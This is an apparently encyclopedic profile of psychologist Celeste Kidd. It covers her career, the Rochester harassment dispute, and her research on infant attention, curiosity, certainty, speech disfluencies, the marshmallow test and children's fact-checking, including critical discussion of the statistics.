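# Celeste Kidd: her career, her research on curiosity and belief, and her path to writing about AI

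## From journalism studies to a laboratory at Berkeley

Celeste Kidd is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people, from infancy onward, choose what to learn and how they become certain of what they believe. She has applied that research to artificial intelligence in an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019 and in a 2023 article in *Science*, written with Abeba Birhane, on how generative AI can distort its users' beliefs.

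She came to psychology by way of the University of Southern California, where she studied print journalism and linguistics and earned a dual honors degree in 2007. Of the two subjects, she took linguistics further. She was already doing research as a student. Child and Family Blog's author profile, *Celeste Kidd*, lists a Provost's Research Fellowship at the university from 2005 to 2007 and a fellowship from the Linguistic Society of America in 2007. It is unclear whether she ever worked as a journalist. That profile mentions no reporting job, and neither do two later ones, also titled *Celeste Kidd*, from the Jacobs Foundation, which funds research on how children learn, and from Stochastic Labs, where she was a resident. She doesn't explain in any of them why she chose science, so it would be a guess to describe her as a reporter who changed careers.

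### Rochester

In 2007, at 24, Kidd applied to many of the leading cognitive science departments in the United States. Her first choice was the University of Rochester in New York, because of Richard Aslin, an expert on infant learning. Aslin had the right equipment and grants, Mother Jones reported in *She Was a Rising Star at a Major University* (2017), and a reputation for supporting students whose interests diverged from his own. Kidd remembered the invitation to interview as "one of the most exciting moments of my life."

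When Kidd was admitted, she planned to divide her time between Aslin's laboratory, which studied infants, and that of T. Florian Jaeger, a newly hired expert in linguistics and computational methods. Her own laboratory now combines infant research and computation in a similar way, but the original arrangement lasted only a year. She left Jaeger's lab in 2008 and, by her account, scrapped a year of work on two projects. Aslin remained her adviser, and a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship supported her from 2008 to 2011.

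Rochester hired her as an assistant professor in 2012, a year before she completed her PhD in brain and cognitive sciences. Her thesis is titled *Rational Approaches to Learning and Development*. Researchers who take a rational approach, in this technical sense, work out what a learner should conclude from given evidence and compare real learners with that standard. They don't assume that a baby reasons things through.

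By then she had a public audience. The earliest coverage listed on the Kidd Lab's *Press* page, from April 2011, is about a study of how "um" and "uh" help toddlers learn new words. Reports on what holds infants' attention followed in May 2012. In October 2012 many stories covered her version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait to get two. *Discover* magazine ranked the marshmallow study 86th among its top 100 science stories of that year. In 2014 she became director of the Rochester Baby Lab and held a research fellowship at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. She also held a visiting position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2015, four years before she spoke at NeurIPS, she received a Google Faculty Research Award in human-computer interaction. In 2016 the press covered her work on whether the helplessness of human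 newborns helped to drive the evolution of human intelligence.

### The harassment dispute

During Kidd's last years at Rochester, there was a dispute over Jaeger's conduct. In the spring of 2016 Aslin and Jessica Cantlon, another professor in the department, complained to the university, alleging that Jaeger had sexually harassed graduate students. Their allegations involved Kidd, who alleged, according to Mother Jones, that Jaeger had pressured her to rent a room in his apartment when she arrived in 2007 and had repeatedly questioned her about her sexual history. According to McGarvey's *Setting a High Bar*, an article in the university's magazine, the university concluded that Jaeger had broken no policy then in force. A second inquiry, after Kidd filed a claim in July 2016, found no retaliation. In August 2017 the complainants went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal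 agency that enforces civil rights law in the workplace. On December 8 Kidd and eight other plaintiffs sued the university, its president and its provost for discrimination, retaliation, breach of contract and defamation, but did not sue Jaeger. Two days earlier *Time* had named as its Person of the Year the "Silence Breakers," people who had spoken out about sexual harassment and assault, including Kidd and Cantlon, as WXXI News reported in *UR professors, "Silence Breakers," among Time Persons of the Year* (2017).

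The university held that it had investigated thoroughly and that the complaints rested largely on hearsay. Its trustees hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to investigate again, and in January 2018 the firm published *The Report of the Independent Investigation* (2018). The lawyers judged Jaeger's behavior between 2007 and 2013 "inappropriate, unprofessional and offensive" and found that several women students had avoided him and the opportunities he offered. They also concluded that he had violated neither university policy nor the law, and that the university had not retaliated. They considered the complaints exaggerated and misleading in many respects, including on Jaeger's treatment of Kidd, though they faulted the university's first investigator for not reading messages that Kidd had offered to provide. The complainants had declined interviews on their lawyers' advice, and they disputed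 the findings at a press conference, which Towler covered in *Report finds no violations in UR Jaeger case*. Jaeger denied harassing any student or retaliating against anyone in a statement that WEOS published as *UR Professor Florian Jaeger issues statement*. In August 2019 the federal judge in *Aslin et al v. University of Rochester et al* (2019) dismissed part of the suit and let other claims, including retaliation, go forward. The ruling did not decide the facts, because a judge at that stage takes plausible allegations as true. The parties settled before trial, in March 2020, for $9.4 million. WXXI News reported in *University of Rochester and harassment plaintiffs reach $9.4 million settlement in lawsuit* that the university's insurer paid the whole sum and no party admitted fault. In a joint statement, the university thanked the plaintiffs for raising their concerns and credited them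 with real improvements to its procedures.

### Berkeley and the honors

Kidd had left for Berkeley in June 2018, and she directs the Kidd Lab there. Sources differ on her rank. WXXI News called her an associate professor in March 2020, but the Jacobs Foundation and Stochastic Labs profiles, which must be later because both mention a 2021 prize, list her as an assistant professor. The notes to *Celeste Kidd, UC Berkeley* (2022), a podcast interview by the AI company Imbue, describe her as a professor of psychology. "Professor" is the safest title to use, though American universities apply it loosely to assistant, associate and full professors. She is also affiliated with the Berkeley Center for New Media, which has funded some of her work on how technology affects what people believe.

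Kidd received two of her earlier prizes from the Cognitive Science Society. In 2010 she won its Computational Modeling Prize in perception and action, for the best paper in that category at the society's annual conference. In 2014 she won the Glushko Dissertation Prize, for outstanding doctoral theses in cognitive science. Both prizes reward the kind of work described as "rational" in her thesis title, in which a psychologist states a theory as a model precise enough to make predictions.

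Three of Kidd's later honors were for early-career researchers. The Jacobs Foundation gave her a research fellowship for 2017 to 2019, through a program for those who study how children learn and develop. The Association for Psychological Science named her a Rising Star in 2019 and gave her its Janet Taylor Spence Award in 2021, for "transformative early career contributions" to psychology. The association has also made her a Fellow. She received a leadership award from Women in Cognitive Science in 2019 and the Distinguished Teaching Award from Berkeley's Division of Social Sciences in 2020.

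### How the laboratory works

Infants cannot describe what they expect or follow instructions, so the lab measures what they do, using tools that include eye-tracking and touchscreen tests. An eye tracker uses a camera, usually mounted below a screen, to film infrared light reflected from the child's eyes, and calculates many times a second where on the screen the child is looking. It records where the child looked, for how long, and at which event in a sequence the child turned away. On a touchscreen, a child who can reach out and tap makes a more deliberate choice by picking which of several things to see next, and the software logs the choice and how long it took. In both kinds of test, the experimenters control what appears and in what order, which the second half of the method requires.

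Looking times are hard to interpret by themselves, because a baby who turns away may have learned everything there was to learn or may have given up. Kidd therefore pairs looking times with an ideal learner model, which calculates statistically what a perfect learner would expect next, given everything seen so far.

Suppose that a toy has popped out of a box on the left eight times and out of a box on the right twice. A learner who started with no preference for either side can estimate the chance of "left" next time as (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75, and the chance of "right" as 0.25. The added one and two represent the learner's initial uncertainty. Without them, a learner who had seen a single toy would be completely sure where the next would appear. The model converts each event into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, another toy on the left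 has a surprisal of about 0.4 and a toy on the right has a surprisal of 2. The model updates the counts and recalculates after each event.

Every event now has a number that doesn't depend on how any child reacted to it, so the researchers can test whether looking and tapping rise and fall with that number. If children's behavior follows the model, that is evidence that they are picking up the same regularities. The size and direction of any departure from the model can also be informative. In the Imbue interview, Kidd described one such departure in adults, whose feeling of certainty tracked their recent successes better than it tracked the strength of the evidence.

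In the same interview, Kidd pointed out a limit of these models, despite their good fit. The simplest ones only count how often each event occurs, as in the example of the boxes. Slightly richer ones, called transitional models, also track which event tends to follow which. Neither kind can represent the idea that a sequence is random. Kidd thinks babies probably can, though she considers it an open question how far even adults can represent randomness. A baby who concludes that a sequence is random has nothing more to learn from it and would look away. A baby overwhelmed by the sequence would also look away, and eye-tracking data cannot distinguish the two. The method therefore supports claims about which events hold a child's attention better than claims about why they do.

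The lab turned to adult belief after Kidd changed her mind about what knowledge is, though its earlier work was not obviously a way to study flat-earthers or chatbot users. In her account for the Jacobs Foundation, she said the most important achievement of her fellowship was realizing that "there is no distinction between knowledge acquisition and belief formation." On this view, what anyone knows is a best guess from a very limited sample of the world. A child who learns a correct word and an adult who adopts a false theory may then be using the same mental processes, so tools built to study one could help explain the other.

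The Jacobs Foundation profile lists later projects at the lab on common-sense reasoning in infants, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, and on the evolution of curiosity across ages and cultures, funded by the Templeton Foundation. The Berkeley Center for New Media funds another listed project, on why people hold unjustified beliefs despite contrary evidence. In her profile for the Child and Family Blog, Kidd wrote of learning how to intervene so that people have "better access to truth in the world." If knowledge is a guess from a small sample, it depends a good deal on what people choose to sample, and infants choose largely by looking.

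## How attention and curiosity select what people learn

A baby encounters more sights and sounds than anyone could take in, so infants have to select a small part of their surroundings to learn from, and the most useful part keeps changing as they learn. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, call this the sampling problem. Young infants innately look toward strong contrast, movement and faces, which helps them find objects, animals and people. But those biases don't help a baby choose which of two unfamiliar toys to keep watching. That choice requires a rule that applies to anything. Since graduate school, Kidd has been testing one candidate, that infants keep attending to events that are neither too predictable nor too surprising.

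Psychologists had suggested something similar since the 1950s, but they had trouble measuring complexity. They judged by eye how complex a picture was for a baby, or inferred it from the same looking times the theory was supposed to explain. Kidd and her colleagues instead calculated how surprising each event should be, without using the baby's behavior.

### Surprisal

The calculation uses a short formula:

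surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the event's probability under the ideal learner model. Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event with a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits. At 0.5 the surprisal is 1 bit, and at 0.01 it is about 6.6 bits.

If k events are possible, and one of them has occurred n times out of N so far, its probability p is (n + 1)/(N + k). Suppose a box has opened ten times and shown a ball every time. With two possible events, ball or no ball, another ball has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.13 bits, while an empty box has a probability of 1/12 and a surprisal of 3.6 bits. If the box is empty, a second empty box in a row has a surprisal of only 2.7 bits.

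### The 2012 experiments

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, used surprisal to predict when 7- and 8-month-olds would stop watching a screen. In the first experiment, each of 42 infants sat on a parent's lap in front of an eye tracker. The parent wore a visor and listened to music to avoid influencing the baby. On the screen, a patterned box opened and closed every two seconds, revealing either a toy or nothing. The toy always appeared the first time, and after that it appeared with a fixed probability, which ranged across trials from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Each trial used a new box and toy, and ended when the baby looked off the screen for more than a second or when 60 seconds had passed, whichever came first.

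In the second experiment, 30 infants saw three boxes, each containing a different object, such as a cookie or a spoon. The objects popped up one at a time, in 32 sequences that ranged from the same object repeating to a random-looking mix of all three.

The time limit kept the surprises modest, because 60 seconds allow about 30 events. The most surprising event a baby could see was a different one after 29 identical ones, and the model still gives that a chance of about 1 in 31, or just under 5 bits of surprise.

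Most infant studies compare average looking times. Kidd and colleagues instead examined whether the baby looked away at each event. Babies were most likely to look away when an event's surprisal, a measure of how improbable it is, was very low or very high. In the first experiment, they were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42.

Timing might also have explained the U. The model can assign extreme probabilities only after a run of observations, so very predictable and very surprising events both tend to come late in a sequence, when a baby may be ready to look away regardless. The researchers therefore used Cox regression, a method that medical statisticians use to study what predicts death. It accounts for the baseline rate of looking away, then tests whether surprisal helps predict when a baby will look away.

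Surprisal did help predict when babies looked away, though its effect in the first experiment was barely significant (p = 0.049, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). Each standard-deviation increase in squared surprisal, which is large at both ends of the scale, multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05. In the second experiment, which used three boxes, the factor was 1.31, and it rose to 1.43 in the transitional model, which takes order into account. When one analysis included both models, only the transitional one remained significant, so the babies were probably following the order of events as well as their frequency. Most of the statistical support for the Goldilocks effect in this paper comes from the second experiment.

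The curve also helps explain the old puzzle of why babies prefer new things in some experiments and familiar ones in others. On the predictable side of the U, the more surprising of two events holds attention better, which looks like a preference for novelty. On the surprising side, the less surprising event does, which looks like a preference for familiarity. Kidd and her coauthors did not claim that surprisal is all that matters to a baby, and they left open whether babies whose attention follows this pattern learn more.

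### Sounds, older children and monkeys

In 2014 the same team, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, tested whether the preference extended from pictures to sounds. For *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, they played 34 infants sequences of up to three noises, such as a door closing, a flute note and a train whistle. The same toy kept appearing in the same box, so only the sounds could explain when a baby looked away. The U-shaped pattern appeared again, but this time it held after statistical controls only in the transitional model, with a factor of 1.15. Order may matter more in hearing, since a spoken word is a sequence of sounds. Kidd and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect an effect of simple frequency. They dropped 40.9 percent of trials because the baby had watched fewer than four events, and after other exclusions they had an average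 of 11.5 of the 32 sequences per infant.

The effect seems to last beyond infancy. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes the same U-shaped pattern in young children under both versions of the model. The finding comes from a 2021 experiment that Kidd coauthored, so it isn't a new or independent test. The review interprets the result as a sign of a low-level, automatic process, a possibility Kidd and her coauthors had raised in the sound study. On this account, perception may filter out events that carry no information and events too odd to trust, without the baby having any strategy for learning.

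Rhesus macaques show the preference too. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (2022), Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, including Kidd, Aslin and Hayden, showed five macaques 80 sequences of shapes popping out of boxes. The monkeys got a little water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked, so watching the shapes earned them nothing extra. They were quickest to look at an event, and least likely to look away, when its surprisal was intermediate. The preference therefore doesn't require human language or teaching.

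Unlike the infants, the monkeys followed frequency more reliably than order. Wu and colleagues decline to call this a species difference, because these monkeys had long practice at tasks that depended on frequency. Kidd still thinks curiosity helps set humans apart. She told Imbue that people specialize to a degree unseen in other animals, and that the way they select information makes this possible. If she is right, the difference must be something other than a preference for moderate surprise.

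Looking takes little effort, and animals that stare at something odd don't always investigate it. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with two buttons and no reward. One button made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge in nearly the same place each time, and the other made it pop up in moderately varied positions. The monkeys already favored certain colors or sides, so the researchers compared their choices with those in a version without the puppet. When the puppet appeared, the estimated chance of choosing the moderately variable button rose from 47.5 to 57.1 percent. In a second experiment, the other button placed the puppet at random, and the chance of choosing the moderately variable one rose from 46.4 to 59.9 percent. Only eight monkeys in the first experiment and five in the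 second played enough for the analysis, but the results are evidence from outside Kidd's group that the effect extends from looking to acting.

### Surprise or learning progress

Infants may track how fast they are learning rather than prefer a particular level of surprisal. This rival theory fits the U just as well. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, trace this "learning progress" hypothesis to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Under this hypothesis, people find it rewarding when their predictions keep improving. Predictions don't improve for things that are very easy or random, so interest should again peak in the middle.

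The two theories make different predictions as a baby sees more events. In a simple example, a shape can appear in any of four places, each with a starting probability of 0.25. Its first appearance has a surprisal of 2 bits, wherever it occurs. That appearance raises the probability of its place to 0.4 and lowers the others to 0.2 each. The information gain is the size of this revision, calculated by multiplying each new probability by log₂(new/old) and adding the results. Here it is about 0.08 bits. After the shape has appeared 25 times in each place, its next appearance still has a surprisal of 2 bits, but the information gain is only about 0.0002 bits. A baby who likes a fixed level of surprise should be as interested as before, while a baby who tracks learning should have lost interest.

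Kidd cautions that her models don't account for babies who recognize a sequence as random and stop watching. A baby who tracks learning progress would stop watching such a sequence without needing any idea of randomness, because it no longer yields information.

*Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) reported that surprise, predictability and learning progress all helped to explain infants' looking. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) studied 8-month-olds who watched a shape reappear in one of four places. The infants looked longer when an event offered more information gain, but surprise made no significant difference. However, the analysis tested only whether looking rose or fell steadily with surprise. That test can miss the Goldilocks effect,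 which is a curve, so the result supports learning progress but doesn't refute Kidd's finding.

The researchers also gave 60 of these children an intelligence test at age three and a half. De Boer and colleagues treat how closely an infant's looking follows information gain as a measure of curiosity, and this measure accounted for 22 percent of the variation in IQ. That's a lot for a few minutes of looking at eight months, and the finding needs repeating. The straight-line analysis that the researchers had registered in advance found no relationship. A more flexible model, which they had chosen before analyzing the data, did find one, but it came from the most curious third of the sample, or 20 children. Most of the parents were also highly educated.

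### A loose definition of curiosity

Whether a baby's long look counts as curiosity depends on the definition. Kidd and Hayden, a neuroscientist, defined curiosity as "a drive state for information," comparable to the desire for food or water. Many psychologists use a stricter definition, under which curiosity is wanting information for its own sake, not for some use. Kidd and Hayden argued that an observer often can't tell whether behavior meets that stricter definition. A child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may just like risk. A monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may expect to see something useful. Since babies and animals can't explain their behavior, Kidd and Hayden thought it premature to sort curiosity into types before collecting more evidence. They suggested studying it with four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen posed about any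 behavior: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it develops.

Other researchers have adopted the definition, and *Curiosity Is Contagious*, an experiment on social influence, uses it. The definition is broad enough to include a baby's glance, an adult's wish to know a trivia answer, and the behavior of Hayden's monkeys, which gave up some juice to find out a couple of seconds early whether they had won a gamble. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

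The popular belief that children are more curious than adults therefore calls for caution. Kidd told Imbue that people tell her this all the time, and that it is sometimes assumed in grants she applies for. She replied, "I don't know that we know that," but did not call it false. A fair comparison would need a common measure, and researchers now mostly time infants' glances and ask adults for ratings.

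### What people know and what they think they know

Adults can report how much they think they know. In a 2009 experiment by Kang and colleagues, which Kidd and Hayden describe, people were most curious about a trivia answer when they were moderately confident they knew it, and least curious when they had no idea or were sure.

Dubey and Griffiths offer a reason for this. In their model, curiosity about something is the chance of needing it multiplied by how much one more exposure would add to one's knowledge. After h exposures a person's confidence is 1 − e^(−h), so one more exposure adds an amount proportional to e^(−h). If the chance of needing something is proportional to how often a person has met it, curiosity is proportional to h·e^(−h), which peaks at one exposure, where confidence is 63 percent. If a person is equally likely to need anything, curiosity is highest for whatever they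 know least about. Whether curiosity peaks in the middle would therefore depend on the environment, and an experiment with 298 online participants supported this.

In a study published in 2019, Kidd and Shirlene Wade measured people's confidence in their knowledge separately from their actual knowledge. They asked online participants 100 trivia questions and analyzed the responses of 87. For each question, participants guessed the answer and rated from 1 to 7 how close they thought they were and how curious they were. Then they saw the answer for five seconds. After an unrelated task, they took a surprise memory test. Three research assistants, who had not seen the participants' ratings, judged how close each guess was to the correct answer.

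Wade and Kidd focused on the 5,973 cases in which a participant guessed wrong and didn't believe the guess was right. Curiosity had a correlation of 0.23 with how close people thought their guesses were, but only 0.09 with how close they really were. So curiosity is more closely related to what people think they know than to what they do know, but both relationships are weak. Even the stronger one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation.

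Participants remembered an answer better if they had been curious about it and if their guess had actually been close. Thinking they were close made little difference to their memory. The logistic regression coefficients for curiosity and actual closeness, 0.26 and 0.27, imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 30 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in either one. From the average score of 61 percent, that would be a rise to about 67 percent. Wade and Kidd overstate the two effects when they describe them as increases of 56 and 57 percent in the probability of a correct answer.

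Wade and Kidd also measured curiosity without manipulating it, so they could not show that it caused the better memory. Newer work with children has the same problem. In the University of Amsterdam's *Curiosity at work* (2025), children remembered more and were keener to explore the topic further when they were curious, but what they already knew may explain part of the difference in memory.

If curiosity depends on metacognition (people's judgment of their own knowledge), misjudging what they know can lead people to pursue the wrong things. Across all trials, Wade and Kidd found that participants who believed their guess was right were more curious about the answer than those who believed it was wrong, probably because they wanted to hear that they were right. These participants were going to see the answer regardless, whereas outside the laboratory, someone who feels sure has to decide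 to check.

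## How people become certain and decide whom to believe

People who feel sure of something seldom look it up. If certainty followed the evidence, they would stop looking at about the right time. In *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018), Kidd and her coauthors tested whether certainty does follow the evidence. They recruited 552 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

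### Certainty and recent success

Each participant tried to work out what the made-up word "daxxy" meant. An object, such as a small red triangle, appeared on the screen, and the participant guessed whether it was daxxy. The computer then showed whether the guess was right, and the participant reported whether they were certain what the word meant. There were 24 rounds, and the word's meaning was one of ten possible rules. The simplest rule was "red." A harder one was "red or small, but not both," and the hardest amounted to a list of four objects.

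Martí and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for the reports of certainty. One used the participant's own record, such as the number of correct guesses so far or in the last few rounds. The other used an ideal learner model, which considers every rule it can build from a few logical pieces and raises the probability of those that fit the answers. Entropy measures how unsure such a learner should be:

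entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

In this formula, p is the probability of each rule, and the sum runs over all the rules. Entropy is therefore the average surprisal of finding out which rule is correct. Two equally likely rules give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits, but if one of two rules has a probability of 0.97, the entropy is about 0.19 bits. The researchers also calculated entropy for the objects, because a learner can know which objects are daxxy without knowing which of several equivalent rules describes them.

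The model predicted people's accuracy fairly well, but not their certainty. Accuracy over the last five rounds was the best single predictor of certainty. When the researchers put the three best predictors of each kind into one analysis, the participants' own record carried most of the weight:

| Predictor of certainty | Based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the last five rounds | Own record | 0.69 |
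| Number of rounds so far (logarithm) | Own record | −0.60 |
| Total correct so far | Own record | 0.54 |
| Entropy over which objects are daxxy | Ideal learner | −0.34 |
| Entropy over which rule is correct | Ideal learner | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Fit of the best rule (logarithm) | Ideal learner | −0.04 (not significant) |

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The word "daxxy" means "red and small," but Ana thinks it means "red." There are eight objects, which differ in color, size and shape, and Ana's rule gives the wrong answer only for the two large red ones. If objects come up at random, her chance of guessing right five times in a row is (6/8)⁵, or about 24 percent. If she does, she feels sure because she has been right every time. But none of the five objects was large and red, so both rules gave the same answers and the evidence favors neither. A learner who began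 with only these two rules, and thought them equally likely, would still have 1 bit of entropy.

Martí said in comments published by ZME Science that people could get their first 19 guesses wrong and still feel very confident if they got the last five right.

The evidence is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Recent accuracy accounted for 58 percent of the variation in average certainty, but entropy over the objects accounted for more. Recent accuracy was the better predictor only when the analysis allowed for differences between people and between rules. Martí and colleagues also acknowledge that recent accuracy had a built-in advantage, because it reflects lapses in a participant's attention, while the model uses only what appeared on the screen.

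A second experiment removed the feedback. 577 people saw all eight objects at once, already sorted into daxxy and not daxxy, reported whether they were certain of the rule, and then sorted the objects themselves. Their sorting accuracy predicted their certainty better than the model did, and the researchers concluded that people still based their certainty on their own performance. But participants reported their certainty before sorting anything, so they had no performance to base it on. People who understood the rule may simply have felt surer of it, which would explain the result at least as well.

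In a third experiment, 536 people reported whether they were certain of each answer, rather than of the rule. Recent accuracy, including the current answer, accounted for 70 percent of the variation in certainty, compared with 61 percent for entropy over the objects. Earlier work on perception, such as judging which of two sounds is louder or which group is larger, had found that certainty follows the evidence closely. Kidd's result therefore applies best to people who are learning an abstract rule and getting feedback.

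### What certainty does for children

In *Learning with certainty in childhood*, Baer and Kidd (2022) reviewed how feeling certain affects learning. They treat certainty as a signal of how good one's own beliefs are. Learners can use it to look for information where they feel unsure, and to compare beliefs about quite different things by how sure they are of each.

Children respond to their own uncertainty before they can talk about it. In one study in the review, 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver more often when a memory test was harder. In another, three-year-olds were less likely to check inside a tube if they had watched an adult hide something there.

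Young children also tend to be overconfident. Baer and Kidd distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell finer degrees of certainty apart, from calibration, how well certainty matches accuracy. Calibration seems to matter more at school. Fifth-graders who were better calibrated about their math answers scored higher on a math test and had improved more by eighth grade, although this correlation can't show that calibration caused the improvement.

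Citing the daxxy experiment, Baer and Kidd warn that a string of lucky guesses could make learners so confident that they stop collecting the evidence that would correct them. Wade and Kidd's finding that curiosity depends on what people think they know makes this more plausible, but neither experiment tested whether people who guessed luckily then lost interest and stayed wrong. Confident people also resist contrary evidence, even from someone equally confident. Baer and Kidd think this resistance helps people whose confidence matches their accuracy by protecting them from other people's overconfident claims.

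The lab later gave children a simpler version of the daxxy task. *Emergence of certainty representations for guiding concept learning* (Yang, Martí and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 71 children aged 4 to 8. Each child had 12 rounds and showed how certain they were by pointing to pictures of a child looking more or less sure. Recent accuracy was again the best predictor of certainty overall. When the researchers split the group by age, they concluded that younger children's certainty followed the strength of the evidence, while older children's followed feedback.

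The evidence for the younger half is thin, so it is unclear whether this change is real, though it would be striking if people's certainty became easier to distort as they grew up. The researchers ranked the predictors by the Akaike information criterion, on which lower scores are better. For the 36 older children, the best feedback predictor scored about 30 points lower than the best evidence predictor. For the 35 younger ones, the best evidence predictor scored lower by less than one point, which is practically a tie. The paper's statistics for how well the model predicts children's accuracy (0.748, with a z value of 30.423) are also identical to those the 2018 paper gives for adults. That is probably a copying error, so the figures are weak evidence about the children.

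### Hesitation as a clue

Children take many of their beliefs from other people, and how someone speaks can help a child interpret what they say. Adults tend to say "um" or "uh" before a word that is rare or new to the conversation, because it takes longer to retrieve. In their 2011 paper *Toddlers use speech disfluencies to predict speakers’ referential intentions*, Kidd, White and Aslin tested whether toddlers use this pattern.

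Each toddler sat in front of an eye tracker and saw pairs of pictures, one of a familiar object, such as a ball, and one of an invented object with an invented name, such as "gorp." A recorded voice named the familiar object twice. The third time, it said either "Look at the..." or "Look at thee, uh..." before naming one of the two. The hesitation came before familiar and new names equally often, so the toddlers could not learn during the experiment to associate it with new names.

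The researchers measured where the toddlers looked in the two seconds before they heard the name. Sixteen children aged about two and a half spent 68 percent of their looking time on the new object when the speaker hesitated, compared with 54 percent when the speaker did not. For 16 two-year-olds, the figures were 57 and 49 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third group of 16, aged about one and a half, showed no difference.

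The new object was both unfamiliar and not yet mentioned, so the experiment can't show which of these the toddlers connected with hesitation. It measured where they looked, not whether they remembered the new words. It also can't show whether they understood that the speaker was struggling for a word or had learned that something new tends to follow "uh." Kidd told Scientific American, "We don't know whether they're reasoning about the speaker's intentions."

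White and colleagues (2019) cite three later papers that found the same effect in young children. One of them, *Uh and euh signal novelty for monolinguals and bilinguals*, also tested children who hear two languages. White and colleagues also cite evidence that children rely on hesitations differently depending on who is speaking, which is hard to explain if they have learned only a fixed association. But there are limits to what children infer. In *Five-Year-Olds' and Adults' Use of Paralinguistic Cues to Overcome Referential Uncertainty* (Thacker, Chambers and Graham, 2018), adults who knew a speaker's favorite color became less likely to expect an object of that color when the speaker hesitated, but the 27 five-year-olds did not.

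The toddlers used hesitation to predict what a speaker would name, not to decide whether to believe the speaker. Kidd later put more weight on signals like hesitation when she argued that chatbots don't express uncertainty the way people do.

### A promise of marshmallows

The marshmallow test is more directly about trust, because a child who waits for the second treat is relying on an adult's promise. Walter Mischel and colleagues began these experiments at Stanford in the late 1960s. Children who waited longer had higher SAT scores years later, among other advantages, and many psychologists took waiting as a measure of self-control. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, pointed out that waiting makes sense only if the child expects the second treat to arrive. A child who is used to theft and broken promises can only be sure of a treat by eating it right away.

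Kidd and her colleagues gave 28 children, aged three and a half to nearly six, a reason to trust or distrust the researcher. Before the test, each child did an art project. The researcher offered some worn crayons and said the child could use them now or wait for better supplies. After two and a half minutes, she brought half of the children a tray of new materials and told the other half that she had made a mistake and there weren't any. She then did the same with stickers. Every child waited both times. The researchers had chosen a crayon jar that was hard to open, and during the second wait the children were too busy drawing to examine the sticker.

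Then the researcher put down a marshmallow, promised a second one if the child waited, and left for up to 15 minutes. Children who had found her reliable waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and the others waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the unreliable group.

Because the researchers assigned children to the groups at random, a difference in self-control is unlikely to explain the nine-minute gap. Mood is another possible explanation, since the second group had just been disappointed twice. The researchers measured smiling, fidgeting and apparent contentment at the start of the wait and found no consistent difference, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a modest one.

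Kidd and colleagues say the experiment does not show that self-control is unimportant. Five children in the reliable group ate the marshmallow early, and poor self-control may be the reason. The experiment changed what children expected of one adult that day but did not measure the expectations they brought from home, so it can't show how much such expectations contributed to the differences between children in Mischel's studies.

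The researchers suggested that beliefs about reliability matter at least as much as self-control. They noted that children in earlier studies had waited about six minutes, half as long as their reliable group and twice as long as their unreliable one. The comparison is rough because the samples were small and the procedures differed slightly. The University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature* makes a similar claim in its title, but Aslin says in it only that both nature and nurture play a role.

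Later research has also found a weaker link between waiting and success in life. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, which focused on children whose mothers had not completed college, found a link with achievement at age 15 that was half as strong as in the original studies. The link shrank by another two thirds when the researchers controlled for other differences between the children. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, a preregistered analysis of the same data, gave more support to the original finding, with significant links for three of five outcomes. Neither paper tests Kidd's explanation, but a weaker link leaves less for either self-control or trust to explain.

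### When children check a claim

People who doubt a factual claim can often check it. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) studied when children do this, using two experiments with 122 children in total.

In the first, 60 children aged 4 to 6 judged 12 statements about animals in an electronic book. Half of the children heard only true statements, while the other half heard four false ones, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The next chapter introduced aliens called zorpies and stated that all of them had exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies, and a child could tap any of them to remove its glasses. After each one, the child could accept the claim, reject it or check another.

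Children who had heard false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, and the others checked 2.17. The typical difference was smaller, because several children in the first group checked all or nearly all of the zorpies and raised its average. Across all pairs of one child from each group, the median difference was about one zorpie. The effect was still significant when the researchers capped each child's count at eight.

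The second experiment, with 62 children aged 4 to 7, varied the share of false statements from 0 to 80 percent. Each statement now appeared as a separate search result in a different voice, so children could not just distrust one speaker. Children checked more when they had heard more falsehoods, and older children adjusted their checking more. With only 12 or 13 children at each level, though, the main result was barely significant (p = 0.041).

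Hearing falsehoods did not make most children cynical. All but seven of the 122 accepted the true claim about the zorpies. The four who rejected it in the second experiment had all heard mostly false statements.

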